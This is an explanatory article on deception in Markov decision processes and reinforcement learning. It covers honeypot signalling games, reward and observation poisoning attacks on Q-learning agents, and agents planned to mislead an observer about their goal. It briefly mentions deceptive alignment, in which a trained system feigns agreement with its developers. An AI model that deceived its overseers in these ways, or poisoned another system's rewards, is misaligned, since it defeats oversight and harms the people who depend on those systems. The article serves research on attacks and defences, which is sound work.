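# Deception and adversarial attacks in Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

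## Decision processes, beliefs and what counts as deception

Since about 2018, some researchers in optimal control (the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system) and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error) have studied how one party misleads another. They use Markov decision processes, which both fields use to model an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. In some of this work, a robot or software agent behaves so as to mislead whoever is watching it. In the rest, an attacker falsifies what a learning or trained agent sees, or the rewards it receives. In both cases, the deceiver tries to cause or maintain a false belief, and the target is the party whose belief or behaviour the deceiver tries to change.

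### Markov decision processes

In the standard account, given in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), a Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. This is called the Markov property. The effects of an action may be uncertain, but the agent always knows its current state.

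A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a long stream of rewards, and the usual choice is the discounted sum. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum for an agent that starts there and follows the policy. The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected sum for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation ties these quantities together:

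$$V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a),\qquad Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s').$$

In words, the best one can get from a state is the best immediate reward plus discounted future value, taken together.

For example, suppose a machine is either working or broken. When it works, the operator can run it gently for a reward of 6, which never breaks it, or run it hard for a reward of 8, which breaks it half the time. When it is broken, the only action is to repair it, for no reward, and it works again at the next step. If $\gamma=0.9$ and running gently is optimal, the value of the working state satisfies $V=6+0.9V$, so it is 60, and the value of the broken state is $0.9\times 60=54$. Running hard once and gently afterwards is worth $8+0.9\,(0.5\times 60+0.5\times 54)=59.3$. This is less than 60, so running gently is optimal and the two values solve the Bellman equation. With $\gamma=0.5$,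 later rewards count for less and running hard is optimal, with a value of 12.8 compared with 12.4 for running gently once and hard afterwards.

Value iteration, which Kaelbling and colleagues describe, starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. In the machine example, again with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first pass gives hard running a value of 8 and gentle running 6, because only the immediate reward counts. The second pass gives gentle running 13.2 and hard running 11.6, and gentle running stays ahead on every later pass.

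Value iteration needs the transition probabilities and the rewards in advance. Q-learning does without them. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, and each time it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$, it makes one correction:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose all estimates start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the operator runs the machine hard, receives a reward of 8 and finds the machine still working. The estimate for hard running rises to 0.8. If someone had tampered with the meter so that it showed −8, the estimate would have fallen to −0.8, and the update rule has no step to detect the error.

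Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function. Somebody who watches the operator run the machine hard might conclude that this earns more reward than it does, or that the operator gives little weight to future rewards.

### Hidden states and the belief update

In many problems the agent does not know which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP with a hidden state. After action $a$ leads to state $s'$, the agent receives observation $o$ with probability $O(s',a,o)$. The agent holds a belief $b$, which is a probability distribution over the states, and revises it after every step.

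The revision follows from Bayes' rule. The agent held belief $b$, took action $a$ and received $o$, and it needs the probability of each state $s'$ in the light of all this:

$$b'(s')=\Pr(s'\mid o,a,b)=\frac{\Pr(o\mid s',a,b)\,\Pr(s'\mid a,b)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

Since the observation depends only on the action and the state reached, the first factor on top is simply $O(s',a,o)$. The second adds up all the ways of getting to $s'$, each weighted by how strongly the agent believed in the starting point. The denominator is the same for every $s'$ and only makes the new probabilities sum to one. Hence

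$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that if an agent has a belief computed in this way, no further record of its past actions and observations would improve its choices. One can therefore treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs, with a policy that maps beliefs to actions. This makes the model attractive for studying deception, because someone who changes the agent's belief can change its action.

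Their Tiger problem is the standard small example. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open either door or listen. Listening gives a reward of −1, and the agent hears a sound from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the wrong side the other 15%. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the problem restarts.

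Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum in the update drops out and only the observation counts. The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. It hears a sound from the left, and the belief becomes

$$\frac{0.85\times 0.5}{0.85\times 0.5+0.15\times 0.5}=0.85.$$

A second sound from the left raises it to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)$, about 0.97, whereas one from the right would return it to 0.5.

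If the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door yields on average $0.85\times 10-0.15\times 100=-6.5$, which is worse than the reward of $-1$ for listening again. At 0.97, opening that door yields about 6.7. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP*, used a milder version of the tiger problem in their experiments on deception, with a penalty of 20 for opening the tiger's door and a game that ends once a door is open. After a single sound, opening the door that seems safer already has an expected reward of 5.5, so one false sound can be enough to make the wrong door seem worth opening.

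### False belief and mere uncertainty

An agent in the Tiger problem can form a badly wrong belief without being deceived. If the tiger is on the left and the noise happens to come from the right, the agent assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the right. If someone played that noise through a loudspeaker to mislead the agent, its update and error would be the same, but it would have been deceived.

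The definition that researchers in this area most readily borrow marks the difference with the word "intentionally". Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, take it from the philosopher James Edwin Mahon. To deceive someone is to "intentionally cause" them to form or keep a false belief, to lose a true one, or to fail to gain a true one. Pawlick and colleagues call the definition broad and think that designers of particular deceptions need more specific ones. Zhang and Zhu also quote it, and say that its use of "belief", which is also a technical term in POMDPs, prompted their work.

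The second half of the definition is contested. In *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahon sets out the objection that someone who only fails to learn a truth, or loses one, has not come to believe anything false. For example, a person can be ignorant of the capital of Estonia without thinking that it is Riga. On this view, hiding a newspaper from someone keeps her from learning the news but does not deceive her.

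Probabilities clearly separate an uncertain agent from a mistaken one at the extremes. An agent that assigns probability 0.5 to the tiger being behind each door is uncertain, and its belief represents that uncertainty, so it keeps listening at a reward of −1 each time. If it instead assigns 0.97 to the wrong door, it is mistaken, and it opens the other door expecting a gain and finds the tiger. There is no natural line between these cases, and an agent that assigns 0.6 to the wrong door is a little of both. A formal definition of deception therefore needs a threshold or a measure of distance from the truth, and rival definitions differ in which they choose.

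Work on decision processes generally counts both false belief and uncertainty as results of deception. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) let their agent either exaggerate, by pretending to head for a decoy, or behave ambiguously, so that all its possible goals seem about equally likely. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) draws a similar line between simulation, where the agent convinces an observer of an entirely false goal, and dissimulation, where it leaves the observer unsure of the true one. Only exaggeration and simulation clearly meet the narrower philosophical standard, which requires a false belief. The distinction also matters in practice, because a target that knows it is unsure can look for more evidence, while a confident one has little reason to.

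The philosophical definition also requires intention. These models replace it with an objective, so the deceiver chooses its actions to bring about the false belief or to gain something from it. *AI Deception* contrasts this with deceptive alignment, in which a trained system feigns agreement with its developers' aims although nobody gave it an explicit incentive to deceive. According to *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (2025), ethologists, who study animal behaviour, define deception without reference to intention, as false communication that improves the deceiver's fitness.

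Some philosophers add the condition that the deceiver must cause the false belief through evidence. Mahon's entry gives the example of a man who believes in vampires because somebody deliberately caused that belief by operating on his brain. On this view, nobody deceived him, because the operation was not evidence. In a POMDP, the condition would count a fake sound at the door as deception, but not an attack that overwrote the agent's stored belief with another number. A Q-learner is a more awkward case because it stores estimates of reward, not a probability distribution over hidden states, so calling a wrong Q-value a false belief stretches the term.

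### Misleading by behaviour and misleading by false signals

Mahon's entry uses an example from Kant in which a man packs a bag as though he were leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. The man tells no lie, but the thief draws the wrong conclusion from the packing. The agents in one half of the literature deceive in this way. The deceiver is the decision-maker inside the MDP, and the target is an observer who watches the agent's behaviour and infers its goal or reward function.

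The observer again uses a Bayesian update, this time with the agent's actions as evidence instead of sounds. Savas and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that hides its destination from possible attackers. Suppose the observer initially thinks the drone is equally likely to be going to a hospital or a warehouse. The observer expects a drone going to the hospital to turn left at a certain junction with probability 0.9, and one going to the warehouse to turn left with probability 0.2. If the drone turns left, the observer's belief in the hospital rises to $0.9\times 0.5/(0.9\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.5)$, about 0.82. If the drone is actually going to the warehouse, it has taken a detour that misled the observer.

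The trick depends on what the observer expects. An observer who thought that drones turn at random, whatever their destination, would infer nothing from the left turn, and the detour would be wasted. The deceiver therefore needs an observer model, which is an assumption about how the observer forms and changes beliefs. If that assumption is wrong, the deceiver's plan can fail.

In the other kind of deception, the target is the decision-maker, a victim agent that is still learning or already trained, and the deceiver falsifies the information it receives. For example, a woman sets the hall clock ten minutes fast so that her husband will leave for the station in time. He reads the clock correctly and reasons correctly from it, but the clock is wrong. An adversary may falsify the observations, as in Zhang and Zhu's "deceptive kernel", a function that replaces each observation with another, possibly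 false, one. Or it may falsify the rewards, as with the tampered meter that showed −8.

The two kinds of deceiver work under different constraints. The drone can mislead only through actions it actually takes, and these use time and fuel. An adversary that forges signals does not have to act out the falsehood, but it needs access to the victim's sensors, rewards or surroundings, and tampering with them may also use resources. Other evidence may also contradict a false signal, as when the husband looks at his watch. The drone does not run this risk, because its left turn is real and would register as a left turn on any instrument.

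## How cybersecurity models of deception reached control and learning

Before control theorists took up deception, security researchers had modelled it as a game between the defender of a computer network and an intruder. They often studied honeypots, decoy machines that waste an intruder's effort and let the defender observe the intruder's methods. In *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security*, Carroll and Grosu (2011) let the defender disguise honeypots as normal machines and normal machines as honeypots.

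### A small honeypot game

Carroll and Grosu used a signalling game, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver revises its belief and then acts. Carroll and Grosu looked for perfect Bayesian equilibria, where neither player would gain if only it changed its strategy, and the receiver's beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule.

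Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, analyzed a small game of this kind. Chance determines whether a machine is real or a honeypot, and the defender labels it as one or the other. The attacker sees only the label, then attacks or withdraws. The choice of label does not itself affect the defender's payoff. Suppose the attacker gains a net 10 from attacking a real machine, loses 15 from attacking a honeypot, and gets 0 from withdrawing.

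Pawlick and Zhu prove that this game has no equilibrium in which the labels reveal which machines are real. If the defender labels truthfully, the attacker attacks the machines labelled real, so the defender would do better to swap the labels. If the defender always swaps them, the attacker learns to attack the machines labelled as honeypots. Among strategies without randomisation, the only equilibria are those in which the defender gives every machine the same label, and either label will do. The attacker then ignores the label and decides based on the share of honeypots in the network, which it knows.

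If $p$ is the share of real machines, the attacker attacks when $10p>15(1-p)$, that is, when $p$ exceeds 0.6. With 39 honeypots among 100 machines, an attack yields $0.61\times 10-0.39\times 15=0.25$ on average. With 41 it yields −0.25, so the attacker withdraws. (The attacker must also react in the same way to the label that the defender never uses, or the defender would have a reason to use it.)

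Those two extra honeypots hardly change the attacker's payoff, but they greatly increase the defender's. Suppose the defender gains 5 from watching an attack on a honeypot, loses 10 when an attacker compromises a real machine, and gains 1 when a real machine escapes attack. Its expected payoff rises from $0.39\times 5-0.61\times 10=-4.15$ to $0.59\times 1=0.59$. Pawlick and Zhu found a similar jump between 40% and 41% honeypots in their numerical example. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) optimises the share of honeypots together with the labels. It also shows that two parties who repeatedly respond to each other's past behaviour will settle into the defender's best equilibrium, provided the share stays close to the optimum.

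The attacker in the small game correctly believes that 41% of the machines are honeypots. Pawlick and Zhu call uniform labelling deceptive because it conceals what each machine is, but on the narrower philosophical view the defender has only kept the attacker uncertain.

The defender also depends on the attacker being unable to check for deception. Davis (2016), in *Deception in Game Theory*, observes that an attacker with unlimited resources could probe every machine before striking, so the defender could deceive only if time mattered. Pawlick and Zhu studied a detector that exposes a false label with some probability. Surprisingly, the defender sometimes did better when the attacker had this detector.

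### Deception over many moves

An intruder in a real network makes many moves, and its beliefs at each stage affect its next move. Horák, Zhu and Bošanský (2017) modelled this in *Manipulating Adversary's Belief* as a one-sided partially observable stochastic game. A stochastic game is a decision process in which two or more parties act, each with its own reward. In the one-sided kind, one party sees the state and the other receives only partial observations. Slides from TECOSA (2022), a research centre at KTH in Stockholm, describe the cyber version as zero-sum (one party's gain is the other's loss), with discounted rewards over an unlimited number of steps.

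*The Partially Observable Games We Play for Cyber Deception* (Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2018) adapted Horák and colleagues' example of a network with several layers, the deepest of which controls physical equipment. The infiltrator can move a layer deeper, quietly steal data, or openly cause damage, which reveals it and forces it to start again from outside. A defender that has detected the infiltrator can block it or "engage" it, letting it continue under observation. The infiltrator knows which layer it has reached, but not whether the defender has detected it.

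In layer 3, the defender loses 45 when an undetected infiltrator steals quietly, but gains 2 from the same theft if it has detected the infiltrator and engages it. Open damage loses the defender 75 in either case, and only blocking prevents that loss. Engaging therefore benefits the defender as long as the infiltrator thinks it is unnoticed and keeps stealing quietly. The defender wants to maintain that belief because an infiltrator that suspected it had been detected would do open damage at once.

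Such games are hard to solve because the infiltrator's belief update depends on what the defender is trying to do. In a POMDP, the agent updates its belief with fixed transition probabilities. Here the next state also depends on the defender's action $d$, so the infiltrator has to weight each possibility by the defender's strategy $\sigma(d\mid s)$, the probability of $d$ in state $s$. If the infiltrator takes action $a$ and observes $o$, its new belief is

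$$b'(s')\propto O(s',a,o)\sum_s b(s)\sum_d \sigma(d\mid s)\,T(s,d,a,s').$$

The defender chooses $\sigma$ based on what the infiltrator will conclude from it, so neither party can solve its part of the problem first. Optimal strategies may also require unlimited memory. If both parties had private information, each would also need beliefs about the other's beliefs, which the one-sided game avoids.

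Ahmadi and colleagues wrote the defender's problem as an optimisation with yes-or-no variables whose constraints must hold for every strategy the infiltrator might use. This is intractable except in small cases, so they limited the infiltrator's memory, computed up to 1,000 strong infiltration strategies, and looked for the defence with the lowest worst-case loss against that set. For a four-layer network, the best defence engaged the infiltrator in the first two layers and blocked it after that. Its worst-case loss was 282, compared with 304 for always engaging and 342 for always blocking. The two computations took about seven minutes in total, and the method also worked on a twelve-layer network.

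The result holds only against the computed strategies. The worst-case loss for four layers was 229 against 10 strategies, 257 against 100 and 282 against 1,000, so a larger set might well contain a worse one. The method also makes the strong assumption that the defender can read the infiltrator's internal memory.

More recent cyber work builds on the one-sided game. In *When to Deceive* (2025), the game describes how the attacker and defender behave under a given deception, and a higher-level decision process chooses when to switch to another, because deceptions cost money and wear off. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) has a similar two-level design and aims to measure how well and for how long each technique keeps the attacker less informed than the defender.

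### An attack model for reinforcement learning

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, extended this line of work to learning agents. The victim is a Q-learning agent that minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. An adversary intercepts the cost signal and replaces it with a false one. Huang and Zhu describe any such attack by the adversary's objective, the information available to it, and the actions it can take.

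The adversary may simply want to make the agent's true costs as high as possible, or it may want the agent to learn a particular policy $w^\dagger$. If $w(\tilde c)$ is the policy that the agent learns from the false costs $\tilde c$, the second objective is

$$\max_{\tilde c}\;\mathbf{1}\{w(\tilde c)=w^\dagger\}-\mathrm{AttackCost}(\tilde c).$$

The first term is 1 if the agent learns the chosen policy and 0 otherwise. The second term penalizes the adversary for interfering. It might count the signals the adversary has changed, possibly with a discount for later ones.

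The machine operator from the earlier example illustrates the four levels of information. An omniscient adversary knows how likely the machine is to break, what every action truly costs in every state, and everything that has happened so far. A peer adversary knows only what the operator knows, namely the past states, actions and costs. An ignorant adversary has seen the past meter readings but not what the machine or the operator did. A blind adversary has seen nothing, so it can only feed in numbers it chose beforehand.

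Huang and Zhu note that an adversary that knows everything may still be limited in what it can do. It may only be able to change a signal by a limited amount, flip its sign at certain times, or interfere in certain states. They can express the restriction to certain states by setting the attack cost to infinity in all others.

Huang and Zhu concentrate on attacks they call stealthy, in which the same action in the same state always produces the same false cost. The agent therefore can't detect the attack by looking for inconsistent costs, but an operator who roughly knew the right reading would still notice a meter that consistently showed −8 for good work. Huang and Zhu also prove when Q-learning converges under such attacks and which policies the adversary can bring about.

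The move from networks to learning agents also changes the mathematics. The honeypot attacker knows that labels may be false and discounts them, so the analysis has to look for an equilibrium. A standard Q-learner takes each signal as genuine, and once its learning rule is fixed, the adversary has an optimisation problem with a single decision-maker. This is much easier to work with than a one-sided game, but it leaves out the possibility that the victim becomes suspicious, which made the honeypot problem interesting.

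### Outside computer networks

The defender of a computer network owns the machines and can disguise them with little effort, whereas a robot that deceives by taking detours spends extra time or energy on them. The robot's observer is not necessarily an intruder and may be unable to interfere.

Unlike a false label on a honeypot, a deceptive patrol can also have effects that don't depend on what anyone believes. If police send extra patrols to a district to suggest that they are guarding something there, the patrols still make crime in that district riskier.

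For falsified signals, the main change is that the victim may now control a physical system. Huang and Zhu give the example of a drone whose reward depends on its GPS-measured distance from a destination, so an attacker who forges the GPS signal also corrupts the reward. Their case study is a water reservoir, where a controller that learns from false costs may release water at the wrong time. The operators cannot restore released water from a backup, as they could a compromised database.

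### What Zhang and Zhu found lacking

By 2020, security researchers were using POMDPs for several purposes, such as planning the steps of a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2012). But Zhang and Zhu found that few security researchers had studied deception in a POMDP or similar model. They name Horák and colleagues and Ahmadi and colleagues as exceptions, and attribute the shortage to the difficulty of solving the games and to a POMDP having only one agent.

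They saw more activity in optimal control and reinforcement learning, and discuss six papers from these fields. Besides Huang and Zhu's, these are *Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018), *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (Wu and colleagues, 2019), *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019), *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) and *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020). Zhang and Zhu praise the work, but make four criticisms:

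- Ornik and Topcu, Zhang, Ma and colleagues, and Rakhsha and colleagues tie deception or attack to a preset objective. In Ornik and Topcu's framework, this objective has to take the form of a reward.
- Wu and colleagues rely on human cognitive bias to explain why the agent might choose badly.
- Wu and colleagues, Russo and Proutiere, Zhang, Ma and colleagues, and Rakhsha and colleagues compute their models on an underlying MDP, without considering that the agent may observe its state only partially.
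- Some of the tactics are "more attacking rather than deceptive". Zhang and Zhu do not say which.

They call these common limitations, but they apply none of them to all six papers and do not name Huang and Zhu under any. They also leave Russo and Proutiere out of the criticism about objectives, which is a little odd because an optimal attack must optimize some objective.

The table lists these papers alongside the cybersecurity models and Zhang and Zhu's own proposal, in which the only goal is to give an agent a false belief.

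| Work | Deceiver | Target | Falsified channel | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and Grosu | Network defender | Attacker | Apparent type of each machine | Protect the network |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Network defender | Infiltrator | Signs that the defender has detected it | Minimise expected loss |
| Ornik and Topcu | Acting agent | Observer | None; the agent misleads by its behaviour | Earn reward that depends on the observer's belief |
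| Wu and colleagues | Adversary | Human decision-maker | Rewards, as a biased person weighs them | Profit from the person's biased choices |
| Huang and Zhu | Adversary | Q-learning agent | Cost signal | Raise the agent's costs or instil a chosen policy |
| Russo and Proutiere | Adversary | Trained agent | Observations | Reduce the agent's reward |
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues | Adversary | Learning agent | Rewards | Instil a chosen policy |
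| Rakhsha and colleagues | Adversary | Learning agent | Rewards and transition probabilities | Instil a chosen policy |
| Zhang and Zhu | Whoever applies the deceptive kernel | Agent in a POMDP | Observations | None beyond a false belief |

### Decision processes in cyber deception today

Security researchers have meanwhile made more use of decision processes themselves. Sahu, Paul and Macwan (2026), in *Network- and Device-Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments Using RL and LLMs*, treat the defence of a power grid as an MDP. An attacker has got between the control centre and the devices that operate the grid. The state describes the network's routing and traffic, and the defender's actions reroute suspicious traffic towards decoy devices. The defender learns the transition probabilities by trial and error. The network part of its reward is

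$$R_c=\lambda_1\frac{N_{pot}}{N_{total}}-\lambda_2\frac{N_{act}}{N_{total}}-\lambda_3 D_{net},$$

where $N_{pot}$ and $N_{act}$ count the attacker's packets that reach decoys and real devices, $N_{total}$ counts all of them, and $D_{net}$ measures the harm to normal traffic. If 70 of 100 packets reach decoys and 30 reach real devices, with $D_{net}=0.1$ and all weights equal to 1, the reward is 0.3.

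This formula ignores what the attacker believes, so a packet that reaches a decoy counts in full even if the attacker has recognised the decoy. Sahu and colleagues partly compensate by scoring how realistic the decoys' answers are and feeding the score back into the learning. They use a large language model to write those answers because they judge the behaviour of a real device too complicated to model as an MDP.

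In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) make the attacker the decision-maker. The attacker is already inside the network and moves along a graph of weaknesses towards a valuable machine. The defender does not know where the attacker is and places a limited number of detectors at random times. The attacker may take several steps between these times. The detectors change the transition probabilities and rewards of the attacker's MDP.

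As in Huang and Zhu's scheme, much depends on information, here what the attacker knows about the detectors. Kouam and Rass compare an attacker that sees exactly where the detectors are, one that has only probabilistic beliefs about them, and a blind one. Suppose there are two equally good routes and one detector. An attacker that sees the detector always takes the other route, while a blind one runs into it half the time. Deception can keep the attacker blind, but the defender may do even better if the attacker judges by how often it has seen each placement. A defender that has usually guarded the left route can then move the detector to the right and expect the attacker there. Kouam and Rass report that careful signalling of this general kind reduces the disadvantage of a visible defence.

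## Deception as earning reward from an observer's false belief

The earliest of the six papers that Zhang and Zhu discuss, *Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018), is also one of the most general. It defines deception for any controlled system with a reward function. An agent pursues an objective while an adversary watches it, tries to infer the objective and wants to prevent the agent from achieving it. The agent's reward depends partly on what the adversary believes, so the agent has a reason to influence that belief. In the paper's running example, robbers want to reach a target and cops want to learn which target it is.

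### A reward that depends on belief

The definition starts with a nominal reward $R(s,a)$, which does not depend on the observer. It adds a belief space $\mathcal B$, the set of all beliefs the observer might hold, and replaces $R$ with a belief-induced reward $L(s,B,a)$. The agent earns this reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ while the observer holds belief $B$. For the delivery drone from the first section, $R$ might be 10 for reaching the warehouse, and $L$ might be 10 if the attackers expect the drone at the hospital but −10 if they are waiting at the warehouse.

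Ornik and Topcu do not specify what the observer's beliefs are about, which could be the agent's goal, its position or its whole reward function. A belief need not be a probability distribution, and in both of their worked examples the observer holds one definite guess at a time. Because that guess is either right or wrong, the examples do not require separating uncertainty from error.

The observer revises its belief as it watches. In the most general version, the next belief may depend on everything the agent has done so far. For most of the paper, though, the observer's learning is memoryless: the probability $f(s,B,a,B')$ that its next belief is $B'$ depends only on the agent's current state and action and on the current belief $B$. The agent looks for the policy that maximises its expected total reward over a fixed number of steps,

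$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}L(s_t,B_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This is an ordinary MDP if one treats each pair $(s,B)$ as a single state. The current pair and the action determine the reward, the probabilities of the agent's next state and the probabilities of the observer's next belief. Nothing that happened earlier matters, which is exactly the Markov property. If $V_t(s,B)$ is the most the agent can expect to earn from step $t$ onwards, the Bellman equation becomes

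$$V_t(s,B)=\max_a\Big[L(s,B,a)+\sum_{s',B'}P(s,a,s')\,f(s,B,a,B')\,V_{t+1}(s',B')\Big],$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the transition probability. Value iteration and the other standard methods then work without change. The resulting policy may prescribe different actions in the same place, depending on what the observer currently thinks and how many steps remain.

An observer can satisfy the memoryless learning assumption and still take past evidence into account. A Bayesian observer does, because its current probabilities already summarize the evidence. So does an observer that uses online inverse reinforcement learning, adjusting its estimate of the agent's reward function a little after each action. But both observers have continuous beliefs, while Ornik and Topcu assume a finite belief space in their work on MDPs. With infinitely many beliefs, the agent's control problem has infinitely many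 states, and for that case they only refer the reader to other work.

### Cops and robbers

In the main example, the agent moves on a grid. At each step, it goes one tile north, south, east or west, or stays still, and its moves always succeed. One of three candidate tiles is its true goal, which gives a nominal reward of 10 for every step the agent spends there. The observer sees every move and knows the three candidates, but not which one is the true goal. The observer's belief is the tile it currently suspects.

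The belief-induced reward at the true goal is +10 if the observer suspects a different tile and −10 if it suspects the right one. The reward is 0 everywhere else.

After each move, the observer keeps its suspicion with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$, it chooses at random among the candidate tiles that the move brought closer to the agent, together with any candidate tile on which the agent now stands. If there are $n$ such tiles and $C$ is the set of them, then

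$$\Pr(B_{t+1}=i)=(1-p)\,\mathbf 1\{B_t=i\}+\frac{p}{n}\,\mathbf 1\{i\in C\}.$$

As before, $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. If no tile qualifies, the observer keeps its suspicion.

Ornik and Topcu set $p=0.1$ in their simulations. Suppose that tile 1 is the true goal and the observer suspects tile 2. The agent steps closer to tiles 1 and 3 and further from tile 2. The observer still suspects tile 2 with probability 0.9, and now suspects tile 1 or tile 3 with probability 0.05 each.

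Now suppose that the agent has reached tile 1, the observer still suspects tile 2, and the agent stays put. Only tile 1 qualifies, so the observer catches on with probability 0.1 at each step. The probability of exactly $k$ rewarded steps is $0.9^{k-1}\times 0.1$, and the average is $1/0.1=10$. The agent can therefore expect to earn 100 before its first penalty. (Ornik and Topcu do not give this figure, but it follows from their rule.)

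An agent that ignores the observer takes the shortest path to its goal and stays there. This policy is the best under the nominal reward but the worst in the long run under the belief-induced reward. Once the observer suspects the correct tile, an agent that stays on it gives the observer no reason to revise that belief. Every further step then earns −10, so the average reward per step tends to −10.

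The optimal policy starts the same way. In the run that Ornik and Topcu describe, the agent reaches its goal after eight steps and stays until the observer identifies the goal. The agent takes one penalty of 10, leaves, and pretends to head for another candidate tile. Once the observer believes this, the agent returns to its goal and starts again. Over 100 simulated runs of 2,000 steps, this policy earned an average reward of about 3.9 per step.

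A visit earns about 100 and ends with a penalty of 10, so an average of 3.9 per step implies a cycle of about 23 steps. The agent spends around twelve of these away from its goal. The agent can't shorten the cycle much, because the observer changes its mind with a probability of at most 0.1 per step in either direction. Restoring the false belief takes about as long as losing it did, and then the agent still has to walk back. Even if the walk back took no time, this routine would average only 4.5.

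The comparison with the shortest-path policy also somewhat overstates the benefit of deception. An agent that knew about the observer but could not deceive it could stay away from its goal and earn 0. Compared with that, deception gains 3.9 per step rather than 13.9.

Ornik and Topcu also restricted where the agent could go. When they barred it from one of the two false goals, it earned almost the same reward as before, because it could still use the other as a decoy. When they barred it from both, it earned much less. It could still walk towards a false goal but not stand on one, and it had more trouble convincing the observer.

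### When the agent does not know the observer

So far, the agent knows what the observer currently believes, how that belief will change, and how it affects the reward. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that this may be unrealistic when the observer is an opponent. They relax these assumptions one at a time, and each time arrive at a kind of decision process that other researchers had already studied.

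**The current belief is unknown.** The agent then sees its own position but not the observer's belief. This is a mixed-observability MDP, a POMDP in which part of the state is visible. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the observer's possible beliefs and updates it with the observer's own learning rule:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{t+1}(B)=\sum_{B'}\Pr\nolimits_t(B')\,f(s_t,B',a_t,B).$$

In the example above, an agent that knew the observer had started out suspecting tile 2 would assign 0.9 to tile 2 and 0.05 to each of the others after one step, then 0.81 and 0.095 after another step of the same kind. The method depends on a good starting distribution, because an agent that is badly wrong about the observer's initial belief may choose a policy that earns little reward.

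Since such problems are hard to solve exactly, Ornik and Topcu used an approximation in their simulation. For each belief the observer might hold, there is an action that would be optimal if the agent knew the observer held it. The agent chose among these actions at random, weighting each by how likely the belief was. It earned less than the fully informed agent, but far more than one that took the shortest path and stayed.

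They also point out that this agent ignored evidence from its rewards. A reward of −10 at the goal proves that the observer has caught on, and a reward of +10 proves that it has not. An agent that used this evidence would always know whether the observer had caught on while it was at its goal, and would have to guess only while it was away. The simulation therefore probably overstates how much an agent loses by not seeing the observer's belief. None of their agents learns about the observer during a run. They suggest that a more realistic agent might first act to find out how the observer learns, and then use this to deceive it.

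**The learning rule is unknown.** Here the agent knows only that the observer's rule belongs to some set $\mathcal F$. It chooses the policy that does best if the least favourable rules in the set apply:

$$\max_\pi\;\inf_{f_0,\dots,f_{T-1}\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}L(s_t,B_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This is a robust MDP. The rule may change from one step to the next, which generally makes the problem easier to solve than if a single unknown rule applied throughout. This also allows for an observer with a memory, as long as its probabilities of changing its mind always stay within the set. In the simulation, the agent knew only that $p$ was between 0.05 and 0.2. The true value was still 0.1, and the agent earned about 3.5 per step.

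**The effect of belief on reward is unknown.** If the agent knows only a range for each reward, it can plan for the lowest value. Ornik and Topcu show that this again gives an ordinary MDP, with every $L(s,B,a)$ replaced by its worst case. The reward can again vary from step to step, as when robbers find a different amount in the bank each time. In the simulation, the agent knew that a step at the goal would earn between 1 and 20 if the observer was mistaken. The actual reward was always 10, and the agent again earned about 3.5 per step.

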